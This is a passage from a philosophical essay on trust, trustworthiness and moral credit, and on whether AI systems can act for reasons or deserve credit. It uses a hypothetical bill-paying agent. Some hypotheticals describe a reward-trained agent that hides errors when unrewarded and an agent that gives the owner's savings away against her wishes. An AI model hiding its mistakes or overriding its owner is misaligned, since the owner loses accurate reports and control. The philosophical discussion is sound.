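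Jones then asks why people need a concept of trustworthiness when they already have one of reliability. Embankments can contain a river, but the river cannot anticipate what anyone will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's attack and adjust to it. People can also take into account that someone else's plans depend on them, and the person with the plans can count on them to do so. They don't always do this. Share traders, for example, spend all day predicting one another's behaviour without caring that others depend on what they do. Jones thinks we talk about trustworthiness to pick out and encourage consideration for people who depend on us, as parents do when they remind a child that other people are counting on her.

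Jones therefore defines one person as trustworthy towards another in some domain if and only if she is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that he was counting on her, if he was, as a compelling reason to act as he expected. Other considerations can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. A bookkeeper who misses a deadline because his house is on fire has not shown himself to be untrustworthy. A trustworthy person must also be able to recognise when someone is counting on her, and for what. If she sees dependence everywhere she will meddle, and if she seldom notices it she will let people down without meaning to. She need not think about any of this each time, because responding to people's dependence may have become routine.

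People can respond to someone's dependence from different motives. One person does so because she is a good friend, another because she is conscientious about her job. Jones calls these background conditions, since they explain why someone treats another's dependence as a reason without themselves being the reason. Fear cannot be a background condition, because a frightened employee pays close attention to what his boss expects only as a guide to what will get him punished. If he knew that the boss could not punish him this time, he would no longer care what the boss was counting on him to do, even if he was as afraid of him as ever. Jones concludes that Baier was right to exclude fear but wrong to look for goodwill as a separate ingredient, since people show a measure of goodwill simply by responding to the fact that someone depends on them.

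On this account, Kant may have been trustworthy all along. Jones supposes that he was obliging, and that if he had known his neighbours set their clocks by him, he would have taken this as a reason to be punctual. His walks did not express that trustworthiness while he took them for his own purposes. If he had found out and kept to his timetable partly for the neighbours' sake, the same walks would have begun to express it. If the neighbours had then learned that he knew, they could have begun to count on his concern for them as well as on his habits, though his behaviour would have looked no different to them.

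Someone could meet Jones's definition and still be of little use to others, because nobody could tell that she met it. Jones therefore describes a more demanding ideal, "rich trustworthiness", which requires a person to signal reliably what others can count on her for. She must do this through her conduct, since saying "trust me" only reassures people who already do. She also has to understand what other people will take as a signal and know the limits of her own competence, so that she neither promises more than she can deliver nor hides what she is good at. Professional certification and candid friends can help with this. People who fail to trust her only because they are prejudiced are themselves at fault.

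Bennett makes two objections to accounts of this type. Suppose I persuade a soft-hearted colleague to cover for an absence I cannot excuse by telling him I could lose my job. I expect him to respond to my dependence on him, and he does, but I am exploiting him, not trusting him. Jones can fairly reply that her 2012 definition concerns trustworthiness, and the colleague may well be trustworthy, which makes him easy to exploit. But the example still shows that someone can expect this kind of response without trusting, so it counts against any theory that says trust requires nothing more than this expectation.

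Bennett's other objection also concerns Andrea and Ben. If Ben came to dinner only because he knew that Andrea was counting on him, he would be treating her dependence as a compelling reason, and she would not be satisfied. One could reply that Andrea has lost Ben's friendship but can still trust him to come to dinner. Bennett would answer that she had trusted him to maintain that friendship. That seems right about close friends, but most people want much less from a bookkeeper. If he keeps honest accounts because his clients depend on him, few of them would mind if he didn't enjoy their company.

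### Can self-interest be enough?

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that trust could rest on self-interest. On his account, I trust you when I expect you to look after my interests in some matter because doing so is in your own interest, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. Hardin did not think that every prediction about what someone will do amounts to trust. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, reports that Hardin agreed with Baier that Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks without trusting him, because Kant did not have their interests at heart when he decided to walk.

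Faulkner shows how much Hardin's account depends on the relationship continuing. In an experiment called the Trust Game, an investor with, say, £100 may pass any part of it to a stranger. The money is multiplied by four on the way, and the stranger then chooses how much to give back. If the investor passes on everything and the stranger returns half of the £400, they each end up with £200. When they expect to keep playing, the stranger has a selfish reason to share, because an investor who gets nothing back will stop investing. He has no such reason in a single game, or when both players know how many rounds there will be. He gains nothing by sharing in the last round, so the investor will not invest in it, which removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the start. Yet people who play once, knowing nothing about each other, generally cooperate, and they think the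 stranger ought to give something back.

Jones uses one of Hardin's own examples against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer lends regimental money to a merchant called Trifonov, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies there was ever an arrangement. Jones argues that Trifonov had treated the officer's dependence on him only as a sign of where his own profit lay, and never as a reason for doing anything. The frightened employee likewise treats the boss's expectations only as a sign of punishment.

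Hardin's theory is more convincing as advice about whom to rely on than as an account of trustworthiness. It explains Trifonov's conduct very well, and an officer who had accepted it would have asked for the money back before he was due to leave. It also suits dealings between people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he likes having them around to daydream about. He looks after most of their interests because he wants to keep the relationship, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he wanted to keep it. He also fails Baier's test, since he depends on their not finding out.

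### Must the trusted person know?

Philip Pettit proposed that trust could work through another selfish motive, the desire to be well thought of. When I visibly trust you, I show you and anyone watching that I have a good opinion of you, and you have a reason to keep it by doing what I rely on you to do. Faulkner objects that you may want my money more than my good opinion, and that if I know nothing about you, I can't tell which you want more. Victoria McGeer argued in 2008 that the desire for esteem is an unstable motive and that building trust on it is manipulative.

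In their joint 2017 theory, McGeer and Pettit hold that when I trust you to do something, I make it clear that I am relying on you and expect this to give you a reason to freely choose to do it. This helps to explain how trusting people can lead them to do what we hope they will, as when the parents lend their teenagers the car. In Bennett's more dramatic example, two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert and one lays down his gun, which gives the other a new reason to disarm. Bennett adds that the gesture will work only if the other stranger's existing values lead him to see it as a reason, and that without some confidence in those values, the first stranger is merely gambling.

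If the reliance has to be made clear, however, nobody can trust a person who doesn't know they are being relied on. Baier thought that people do this all the time. In an example from Katherine Hawley, a parent relies on a friend's promise to her daughter to bring her home from a party, though the friend may never have thought about the parent. McGeer and Pettit could reply that reliance can be obvious even if no one mentions it. A passenger who falls asleep on a train shows everyone in the carriage that he is counting on them not to rob him. But the parent has shown the friend nothing, so McGeer and Pettit would have to say that she only relies on the promise. This is a real problem for their view, because much of what people ordinarily call trust is like the parent's.

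### Trust without a special motive

Holton explains trust by the attitude of the person who trusts. We can treat someone as a thing to be predicted and managed, or as a person who is responsible for what he does. Holton, drawing on P. F. Strawson, calls the second attitude the participant stance. To trust someone is to rely on him from within this stance, and so to be ready to feel betrayed if he fails. The neighbours would not feel betrayed by Kant, nor would the trickster feel betrayed by a victim who kept her money. In later work with Jacopo Domenicucci, Holton places less emphasis on betrayal.

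*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for both Baier and Holton by arguing that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. A patient who can reach only one surgeon has an excellent reason to rely on her, but that is not a reason to trust her. The puzzle may be less serious than it looks, because if trust is reliance plus a further attitude, circumstances could give the patient a reason to rely on the surgeon but not for the further attitude.

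Hawley has a more damaging objection. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, and he treats her as a responsible person, but it doesn't follow that he trusts her to make it. He may know that she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them. Holton can reply that her partner trusts her to make dinner only if he is ready to feel betrayed when she doesn't, but Holton then needs to explain when such readiness is appropriate. Margaret Urban Walker, who developed Holton's idea, says that to trust people is to expect them to act as they should, not merely to predict that they will. Hawley still wants to know what facts make such an expectation fitting.

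Her own answer is that trust is fitting when the other person has a commitment. To trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. She contrasts this with a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities. Others may plan to eat what he leaves, but he has no commitment to feed them, so he lets nobody down if he finishes his lunch one day. The parent does trust her daughter's friend, because the friend has made a promise, though not to the parent.

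Hawley also wants a theory that explains distrust. We can distrust someone who is merely careless, which is hard to explain if trust requires goodwill, since distrust would then naturally involve expecting ill will. On her view, to distrust someone is to believe that he has a commitment but be unwilling to rely on him to meet it. In a counterexample Jason D'Cruz gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default on their loans. He thinks they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

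Hawley disagrees most sharply with Baier and Jones in claiming that a person is trustworthy in some respect if he acts in line with his commitment, whatever his motive. Bennett tests this claim with the case of Charlie, who has promised to come to dinner on Thursday. Charlie is forgetful, and she has also accepted David's invitation for that evening, which happens to be to the same dinner. Her host can be confident that she will arrive, and she will do what she promised, but only by accident. Bennett concludes that trust must include an expectation that the other person's commitment will motivate her to act.

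Hawley could reply that Charlie's problem is that she is unreliable, not that she lacks a motive, since she would miss most other dinners. But suppose David always happens to invite Charlie to whatever she has forgotten. She would then turn up every time, and it would still be odd to call her trustworthy. The case resembles Arpaly's world in which an invisible hand keeps the shopkeeper honest, although the doubt there is about moral credit rather than trustworthiness. Anyone who doubts that Charlie is trustworthy in this case thinks that a trustworthy person must do more than reliably meet her commitments.

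Andrew Kirton objects that people sometimes trust others to set a commitment aside. He describes a sailor struggling in the water after the ship sank. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, but the rescuers followed their duty to save officers first. The sailor nearly drowned and felt betrayed. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit and to come with a role, so she might say that the rescuers were also committed to helping whoever was in most danger. But if every reasonable hope can be matched with an unspoken commitment, the theory does little to help us work out whom we can trust, or what we can trust them to do.

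The table below compares what the accounts require of the trusted party.

| Account | Does the trusted party's motive matter? | Must it know of the trust? | Must it respond to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier, 1986 | Yes, it must have goodwill | No | Not stated, though using discretion well takes judgement |
| Jones, 1996 | Yes, it must have goodwill | Yes, to be moved by the thought of it | Yes, to the fact that someone is counting on it |
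| Jones, 2012 | Indirectly: many motives will do, but not fear or self-interest | Not to be trustworthy, but it must be able to recognise when someone is counting on it | Yes, to the fact that someone is counting on it |
| Hardin | Yes, it must have an interest of its own in serving the truster's | It must at least know what the truster expects | Only to reasons of self-interest |
| McGeer and Pettit | Indirectly: the truster's reliance must carry weight with it | Yes | Yes, to the truster's evident reliance |
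| Holton | No | No | Not stated, though the truster treats it as responsible for its actions |
| Hawley | No | No | No, but it must have a commitment and meet it |

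## Can moral credit and trustworthiness come apart?

If Hawley is right that people are trustworthy whenever they meet their commitments, whatever their motives, someone can easily be trustworthy without deserving moral credit. This is harder to show if trustworthiness requires goodwill, or a response to the fact that someone is counting on you, because the motives that make a person trustworthy may also earn her credit. Nor is it obvious that someone can deserve moral credit without being trustworthy, since people tend to admire and trust the same friends.

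### Trustworthy without credit

Suppose the woman's finances are simple, and the developer of her rule-following agent has written a rule for every kind of mistake that will ever occur in them. The agent follows these rules perfectly for the rest of her life. It never keeps money that belongs to someone else, but nobody's claim to the money affects what it does. It deserves no more credit than Arpaly's shopkeeper does in the world where the profit motive never leads him to act wrongly.

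Hawley could call this agent trustworthy, provided that it has a commitment to keep honest accounts. Baier would say that the woman merely relies on it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency* (D'Cruz 2015) gives some support to Baier's side. D'Cruz imagines a babysitter who would neglect the child if her friends came to the house. Her friends live in a faraway country, so a visit is about as unlikely as her having an aneurysm. He argues that parents who believe this about her still do not really trust her. Neglecting the child because of her friends would show that she had never cared enough about the job, whereas neglecting the child because of an aneurysm would not. Trustworthiness therefore seems to depend partly on cases that will never arise. The implications are less clear for an agent that lacks a rule for, say, a stranger's inheritance. The agent has never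 cared about anyone's claims, but it also has no competing attachments to distract it from the rules it does have.

A human example avoids this difficulty. Imagine a loyal bookkeeper who cares only that his client is counting on him. She counts on him to be honest with suppliers, so he reports the refund. If she had counted on him to hide it, he would have hidden it just as readily. He meets the definition in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, because he is competent and treats her dependence on him as a compelling reason. But the supplier's claim to the money plays no part in his decision, so he deserves no credit for his honesty towards the supplier, though he may deserve some for his loyalty.

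### Credit without trustworthiness

Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. She considers him untrustworthy as a babysitter "however great his good will", because the parents left him in charge only of the child. She makes the same complaint about a friend who hears your troubles in confidence and then tries to remove their cause without asking. In another example, a stranger seizes a reader from behind in the library stacks, does her no harm, and sincerely explains that this was meant to teach her to be more careful, though she had never entrusted strangers with her long-term education.

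These cases show that goodwill is not enough for trustworthiness, but they don't show that someone who deserves moral credit can be untrustworthy. People deserve credit for right actions, and painting other people's walls without permission probably isn't right. But suppose that earlier in the evening the child had a nightmare, and the babysitter sat with her for two hours simply because she was frightened. He deserves credit for that, but the parents would still have good reason not to trust him to leave their walls alone next time.

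The limits of a task are not always easy to see. Baier recalls friendly postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who read her postcards and told her that her relatives were about to arrive. Most people would think these postmen had overstepped. But because they took an interest in her affairs, they knew when she had moved and brought her post to the new address without being asked.

Incompetence can also make a well-meaning agent untrustworthy. The claim-weighing agent returned the £270 because it belonged to the supplier, and it had good grounds for thinking so. If machines can earn moral credit at all, that should be enough to earn it, since even Isserow's competence condition requires only justified beliefs about the action. But for the woman's trust to be warranted, the agent must also be competent next month, when a thief writes to claim a refund that never existed.

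The third kind of case is an admirable act by someone of unstable character. *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* (Hurka 2006) describes a soldier who has always been timid but throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Hurka thinks it would be obnoxious for a committee to withhold his medal because it did not know whether the act was in character. Aristotle held that an act that does not come from a firm and unchangeable character may be what a brave person would do, but is not itself brave. Hurka replies that this conflicts with how we ordinarily speak. If a companion gives $20 to a homeless person out of concern, having never done such a thing before, we can call the act uncharacteristically generous without contradicting ourselves. We would take the compliment back only if we learned that our companion did it to impress us.

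People who act out of character can have strong motives. The soldier's wish to save his comrades was stronger at that moment than his wish to live. One could object that such people are usually moved by something trivial, such as the look on a stranger's face, or by a whim that any stronger impulse would have defeated. Hurka accepts that this is often so, but someone else's kindness may be stable only because nothing strong has ever opposed it. The objection also treats a stable character only as evidence of how deep the motive was when the person acted, which concedes that the motive at that time is what counts.

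Philosophers are more divided over wicked people. Roger Crisp describes Ronnie, a malicious gangster who once saves someone from danger because he genuinely wants to help, and Crisp thinks he deserves full credit. Rosalind Hursthouse doubts that we can attribute anything as noble as moral motivation to someone so vile. *Manifestations of Virtue* (Ali 2020) takes a position between them. Ali argues that an act doesn't earn credit just because the right desire caused it. For example, Alp badly wants to make you laugh, and noticing how badly he wants it makes him so nervous that he blurts out a joke he had resolved never to tell again. His desire caused the joke, but not in the right way. Ali concludes that a praiseworthy act need not come from a virtuous character, but must come from a motivational state that we can't explain without referring to the virtues. This makes credit harder to earn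 than Crisp supposes, but Ronnie could still earn it without being a good man. Even if he did, one rescue wouldn't persuade anyone who knew him to trust him with a loan.

If machines can earn credit, the bill-paying agent has a variant for each of the four combinations of credit and trustworthiness. The upper right-hand cell can be filled only if an agent can be trustworthy without responding to anyone's claims, which Baier and Jones would deny.

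| | Deserves credit for reporting the refund | Deserves no credit for reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy with the woman's accounts | A claim-weighing agent that checks every claim against her records and keeps to the tasks she gave it | A rule-following agent whose rules cover every case it will meet |
| Not trustworthy with them | A claim-weighing agent that believes fraudsters' letters, or that gives her savings to people who need them more | A reward-trained agent that will keep quiet about the next mistake if it sees no sign of a reward |

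The woman might have no way of knowing that the rules in the upper-right cell were complete. Her trust would then be unjustified, even though it was well-grounded.

### Why the two come apart

Moral credit is for something an agent has already done. The soldier deserves it even though he dies in the act, and the dog-lover keeps hers whatever she would have done for her dog. Trustworthiness concerns what an agent would do over a range of cases, and someone can be trustworthy even if no one ever relies on her. D'Cruz points out that we can speak of a one-off generous act by someone who isn't generous, but we can hardly call an act trustworthy without assuming that the person is generally reliable.

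D'Cruz also makes an argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if we stopped believing people can behave consistently across situations, we would have to give up much of our gratitude and admiration as well as our trust. That may be true, because it is hard to hold people to any standard if we think trivial changes in their surroundings determine what they do. But it would show only that we must think people capable of consistency to admire them. It wouldn't follow that an act deserves admiration only if the person who did it is consistent, and D'Cruz himself accepts that one-off acts can be courageous or compassionate.

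Trustworthiness also depends on the task and on who is doing the trusting. An agent that keeps the woman's affairs private is trustworthy to her, but not to a son who is counting on it to tell him what she spends. The credit it deserves for reporting the refund does not depend on who is asking. Faulkner argues that simply trusting someone is more basic than trusting them to do something, and Noonan (2021) responds to this argument in *No Trust is Hybrid*. Even if Faulkner is right, trustworthiness still depends on who is trusting, since a person may be worthy of her sister's trust but not her employer's.

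Finally, a task may require skills that have nothing to do with morality. A kind man who can't add is no less virtuous, but he isn't trustworthy as a bookkeeper. By contrast, Jones observes that honesty includes the social skill it needs, so someone who can't tell honesty from rudeness is to that extent less virtuous.

### Is trustworthiness a virtue?

If trustworthiness is a virtue, it seems nobody could have it without deserving praise. Potter's *How Can I Be Trusted* defends the view that it is a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes specific trustworthiness, found in a particular relationship, from full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. Fully trustworthy people take care of what others entrust to them because of the sort of people they are. Following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, Potter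 adds that they care for these things neither too little nor too much, as in the case of the purple nursery.

On Potter's account, a fully trustworthy person responds to trust in whatever way is appropriate, given her relationship to the truster and the other virtues she has or should have, such as justice. A disposition to do whatever people trust you to do would be a strange virtue, since someone may trust you to hide a murder.

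Jones replies that trustworthiness can't be a virtue. If it were, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and morality can never require us to show a vice. But morality can require us to be untrustworthy to someone. For example, a spy might work her way into the command of a genocidal army. The army counts on her to advance its cause and the resistance counts on her to stop it, so she can be trustworthy to one only by being untrustworthy to the other.

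Other virtues can also lead to hard choices. A benevolent person may have enough food for only one of two hungry people. Jones thinks that the benevolent person's conflict is of a different kind from the spy's, because more food would resolve it, whereas nothing could allow the spy to do what both sides are counting on her to do. Loyalty means keeping faith with a commitment, so a person with divided loyalties might escape the conflict by rightly giving one commitment up. The spy can't escape this way, because the army's generals will go on counting on her even if she privately renounces it.

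The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests two replies for Potter. She could say that the spy disappoints the army's trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. Either reply protects the claim that full trustworthiness is a virtue, and Jones's argument works best against specific trustworthiness, which Potter doesn't claim is a virtue. But if full trustworthiness includes knowing when justice requires you to let someone down, a fully trustworthy person may be of no use to the person counting on her. The generals, for example, would be badly mistaken to rely on the spy, however admirable she is.

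So Potter and Jones can both be largely right, because they describe different properties. Full trustworthiness would reflect well on anyone who had it, although a virtuous person can still do a particular right thing for a reason that earns her no credit. *Trustworthiness as a virtue*, a thesis that also defends the virtue theory, holds that the trait combines moral and intellectual excellences. These would help a person recognise the limits of her competence, but they would not make her good at accounts. A woman choosing a bookkeeper needs to know whether he is trustworthy in the specific sense, which here means trustworthy to her, with her money.

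### What trustworthy people do with discretion

Most people will never face a conflict like that of Jones's spy, but trustworthiness and morality may also diverge in ordinary life, when something happens that the truster did not foresee and the trusted person has to decide what to do. In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2025) asks what trustworthiness requires in such cases.

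Trustworthiness can't always require completing as much of the task as possible. If your boss sends you to buy four fancy pastries for four important guests and the only bakery has three left, it is better to buy none than to offend a guest. Trustworthiness also doesn't require doing whatever is best for the truster. Limor is ill at home and asks her friend Deedee for a yogurt with 3% fat. The shop has only fat-free yogurt, which Limor dislikes, and yogurt with 5%. Deedee buys the fat-free one because it is healthier. Shemmer thinks this is untrustworthy even if Deedee is right about Limor's health, so Deedee, like the babysitter, oversteps out of concern.

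Shemmer also denies that a trustworthy person must do what morality requires. In his variation on *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone sends Al Neri to kill a rival, but a passing police car makes the killing impossible. Morality requires Neri to give up the murder and tell the police about the plan, but doing so would hardly be trustworthy towards Corleone.

According to Shemmer, the trusted person should do what the truster would have wanted had she thought about the situation in advance. This needs qualifying, because people sometimes want things that make no sense given their own goals. Suppose Dora, already drunk, gives Frieda her car keys for safekeeping until the end of the party, when Dora is even drunker. Dora would probably want Frieda to follow the wishes of a sober Dora in a matter of life and death. But someone who asks you to post a job application to a philosophy department does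 not want you to shred it because a wiser applicant would choose another career. Shemmer concludes that we should correct the truster's wishes only in ways she would have wanted.

What a truster can expect is also limited. Suppose Al, a petty criminal, collects protection money but won't use violence. When a shopkeeper refuses to pay, Al's boss would want him to break the man's nose. Al's refusal doesn't count against his trustworthiness, because he would have refused if the boss had asked him at the start. Arnold, who works for the same boss and enjoys breaking noses, would have agreed, so he has no such excuse. On Shemmer's account, Arnold does the trustworthy thing when he breaks the nose, although he deserves no credit for it.

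Arnold's boss needs some way to distinguish the men he can count on when plans go wrong from those he can't, and the usual word for the men he can count on is "trustworthy", though Potter could say that Arnold is merely obedient. Shemmer says he is describing what trustworthiness requires, not arguing that anyone ought to be trustworthy. He also offers a good explanation of why people are tempted to equate trustworthiness with morality. Most trusters want the people they trust to behave morally, so doing what the truster would have wanted is usually also the right thing to do.

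Moral credit and trustworthiness might not conflict if the woman would rather have kept the refund. If she would have wanted her agent to say nothing, Shemmer's principle favours silence. But a claim-weighing agent would have refused to hide the money if she had asked it to at the start, so on his account it can report the error and remain trustworthy to her. He adds that there is more pressure on someone who should have realised that such a refusal would have cost him the job. An agent that won't help its owner keep other people's money would therefore do well to tell her so before she gives it her bank details.

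### Credit as evidence of trustworthiness

Credit for past actions is evidence of future good conduct, though not a guarantee. Hurka accepts that deep motives are often stable, and that virtuous dispositions may be the most reliable source of virtuous acts. If we know that a bookkeeper returned a refund because it belonged to the supplier, we have some idea of what he will do if a shop sends him two heaters when he ordered one. We would have less idea if we knew only that he returned the refund.

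Good conduct in one task is weaker evidence about the next when the two tasks differ. In D'Cruz's examples, a colleague who is always on time for department meetings may be late to drive your children to day care, and a new lover who has resisted temptation may give in once the passion fades. Philosophers known as situationists go further and conclude from experiments in social psychology that hardly anyone has a consistent character. In one experiment, people in a hurry were six times less likely to help a person in distress. In another, people were five times less likely to help an injured man when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. D'Cruz thinks the situationist conclusion goes far beyond the evidence, and it probably does, but the experiments are a good reason not to infer too much from one kind act done in easy conditions.

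Credit is also better evidence of willingness than of competence or restraint. The parents can infer from the babysitter's two hours at the bedside that he cares about their daughter, but not what he will do with a tin of paint. The woman can't tell from the agent's honest report whether it can spot a forged letter. She would learn more from several years of correct accounts, with a few attempted frauds in that time, even if the agent did nothing that deserved much praise.

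Learning that an action deserved no credit can be just as useful. If your companion gave the $20 only to impress you, she may well walk past the next homeless person when she is alone. Likewise, if the woman discovers that her agent reports errors only for a reward, she knows to worry about the errors it gets no reward for reporting.

Judgements of credit can depend on a person's record, however, because motives are hard to observe and people often infer them from what someone has done on other occasions. An employer who infers a bookkeeper's good character from ten years of honest work counts the same evidence twice if she treats that character as a further reason to be impressed.

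## Can an AI system earn moral credit?

The claim-weighing agent deserves credit for reporting the refund only if it is the kind of thing that can deserve credit. If a gust of wind had blown the supplier's £270 back to it, the wind would deserve no praise. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for being able to deserve credit. A candidate may have to be able to act, act for reasons, understand those reasons, have conscious experiences, or answer for what it does.

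Most of this literature discusses "moral agents" in general and focuses on blame more than praise. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes two levels of agency. An agent at the lower level has moral concepts and acts intentionally, so it can do right and wrong, but it is not accountable for what it does. Semler puts children there, along with Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without meaning to and only partly knows that he has done wrong. The higher level, accountability, also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. It isn't obvious which level credit requires. People praise small children for sharing, and Robison points out that the conditions for praise may differ from those for blame.

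### Acting at all

On the standard theory of action, an agent acts only when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behavior in the right way. Someone who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure has not acted. Semler argues that current AI systems don't act either because, on two leading theories of the mind, they lack mental states.

On Daniel Dennett's account, a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and recommended it for chess computers. Semler replies that we can explain and predict a chess program's behaviour at least as well by knowing how it works. If a rule of chess changed, a human player would learn the new one, but a program that stopped learning when its training ended would keep breaking it however often it lost. A small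 change in a question's wording can alter a language model's answer so much that we would have to attribute new beliefs to the model in every conversation.

According to the other theory, mental states are internal representations of the world. Semler finds mixed evidence for such representations in AI models. One study found that a model trained on Othello represented the board internally, but later tests on a wider range of tasks suggested that such representations were not robust.

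Semler's evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, mostly chatbots. Semler also accepts that a thing can have mental states even if its behaviour has another explanation, just as a piano can produce harmony while being a set of hammers that strike strings. Dennett's theory therefore depends here on how useful the intentional stance is, and it seems more useful for an agent that works on a task for weeks and keeps notes than for a chatbot. To predict what the woman's agent will do if the supplier waives its claim, one would ask what the agent has read and what it is trying to achieve, since calculating word probabilities would be impractical.

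Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that usefulness is the wrong test. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, which Keshet calls derived meaning. A thermometer that reads wrongly is faulty, not mistaken. But when someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought has meaning for that person, which Keshet calls intrinsic meaning.

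Keshet argues that an agent is morally responsible only if its actions express its commitments. This requires a kind of free will that consists of having thoughts with intrinsic meaning and being able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet concludes that language models are not responsible for anything because they have neither ability, and supports this by describing how they produce text. A model calculates the probabilities of the possible next fragments, and a sampling procedure then selects one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, which may look like choice. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce that reasoning in the same way. If they compare several drafts, they typically pick one by its frequency or score, not because they recognise that better reasons support it.

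Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but a model doesn't need randomness, because it can take the most probable fragment each time. The important question is whether the calculation that produces the probabilities could amount to weighing reasons. Calling the calculation statistical doesn't rule that out, because a process can have both a mechanical description and a higher-level one.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right internal organisation, including an AI system, could have real beliefs. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is a good objection to judging minds by behaviour alone, but functionalists also consider what happens between input and output. To answer them, Keshet would need to show that a state could play the entire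 role of a belief and still lack meaning. Keshet relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, which functionalists have never accepted. Whether current systems act therefore depends on a dispute about the mind that more facts about language models may not settle.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, discuss weapons that select their own targets. They first argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. Their second argument supposes that the weapon decides as well as a human soldier would. It goes roughly as follows:

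1. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action or finding it salient when thinking about what to do.
2. Machines have no such attitudes.
3. Machines therefore never act for reasons, and so never for the right reasons.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
5. There is therefore a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions, however good the decisions are.

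They defend the fourth step with two examples of soldiers. One is a racist who fights on the just side and obeys the laws of war, but kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who can't appreciate moral reasons at all. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if his conduct was faultless. The sociopath is the better comparison, since a machine would have no hatred either.

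*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue against Purves and colleagues that, because ordinary soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, it may be better to send a machine that can't act for the wrong ones. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first would choose whom to kill.

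These replies do not challenge the first three steps, which are the ones that matter for credit. If those steps are sound, no machine can meet the Right Reasons Thesis. Purves and colleagues note that the weapons they discuss could not perform morally worthy actions. But they had in mind narrow systems that could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms. Language models can do both, so the second step needs a new defence.

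Semler gives a different argument for the same conclusion, one that allows that a system might act for reasons without having mental states. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some systems trained by reward do this in a minimal sense, because they represent what would follow from each option and choose the one with the highest predicted long-term reward. Even if chatbots act for reasons in this sense, Semler doubts that the reasons are moral ones. Developers have people rank a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce answers that people would rank highly. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, this training would have produced a sexist chatbot. Semler compares a chatbot that avoids sexist answers to a man who avoids telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

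This describes the reward-trained agent well, but other systems trained by reward need not be like that. A kind child might have grown up cruel if her parents had praised cruelty, but she need not be acting for praise. Semler replies to this comparison that children eventually learn to reflect critically on moral principles, which AI systems trained in this way do not seem able to do. That difference may be real, but it concerns a system's understanding rather than its motivation.

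### Does Arpaly's account lower the bar?

Semler requires a responsible agent to recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people, but it fails this requirement because it treats people and table legs alike. Huckleberry Finn seems to fail it too, since he thinks all the moral reasons favour turning Jim in.

Arpaly doesn't require this recognition, or any belief that the action is right. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* presents her view as lowering the cognitive requirements so that people like Huck can meet them. The woman's agent would need only an intrinsic desire to respect claims like the supplier's, not a theory of property or a concept of duty.

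Arpaly's account is of limited help to machines. It credits Huck for having the right concern even though his moral theory is wrong. Language models can usually say what is right and explain why, but it is unclear whether they care about anything, so the account drops the requirement they most easily appear to meet and keeps the one in doubt. Semler cites Arpaly against them, arguing that a chatbot tracks what people approve of and not what makes an answer right.

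How hard it is for a machine to satisfy Arpaly's account therefore depends on one's theory of desire. On a popular theory that goes back to Hume, a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. The claim-weighing agent, as described, would then have the desire her account requires, because the supplier's claim leads it to report errors even when it has nothing to gain. But if desires must involve feeling, her account is no easier for a machine to satisfy than one that explicitly requires consciousness.

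### Understanding

Someone who does the right thing only by copying others seems to deserve less credit than someone who understands why it is right. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a machine could in principle respond correctly to moral reasons and still not be responsible for what it did, because it deferred to others' moral judgement.

Semler uses Alison Hills's account of moral understanding, on which a person who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar but different cases. Semler argues that language models do well on the surface but badly when the cases change. In the studies Semler cites, models struggled to combine several steps of reasoning and often gave up correct answers when a user offered a bad counterargument. But these studies used models no newer than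 OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning, so a general claim that they can't reason is no longer good grounds for denying that they understand. Giving in to bad arguments, where models still do it, is stronger evidence that they lack understanding, because someone who understands why stealing is wrong doesn't change her mind whenever somebody objects.

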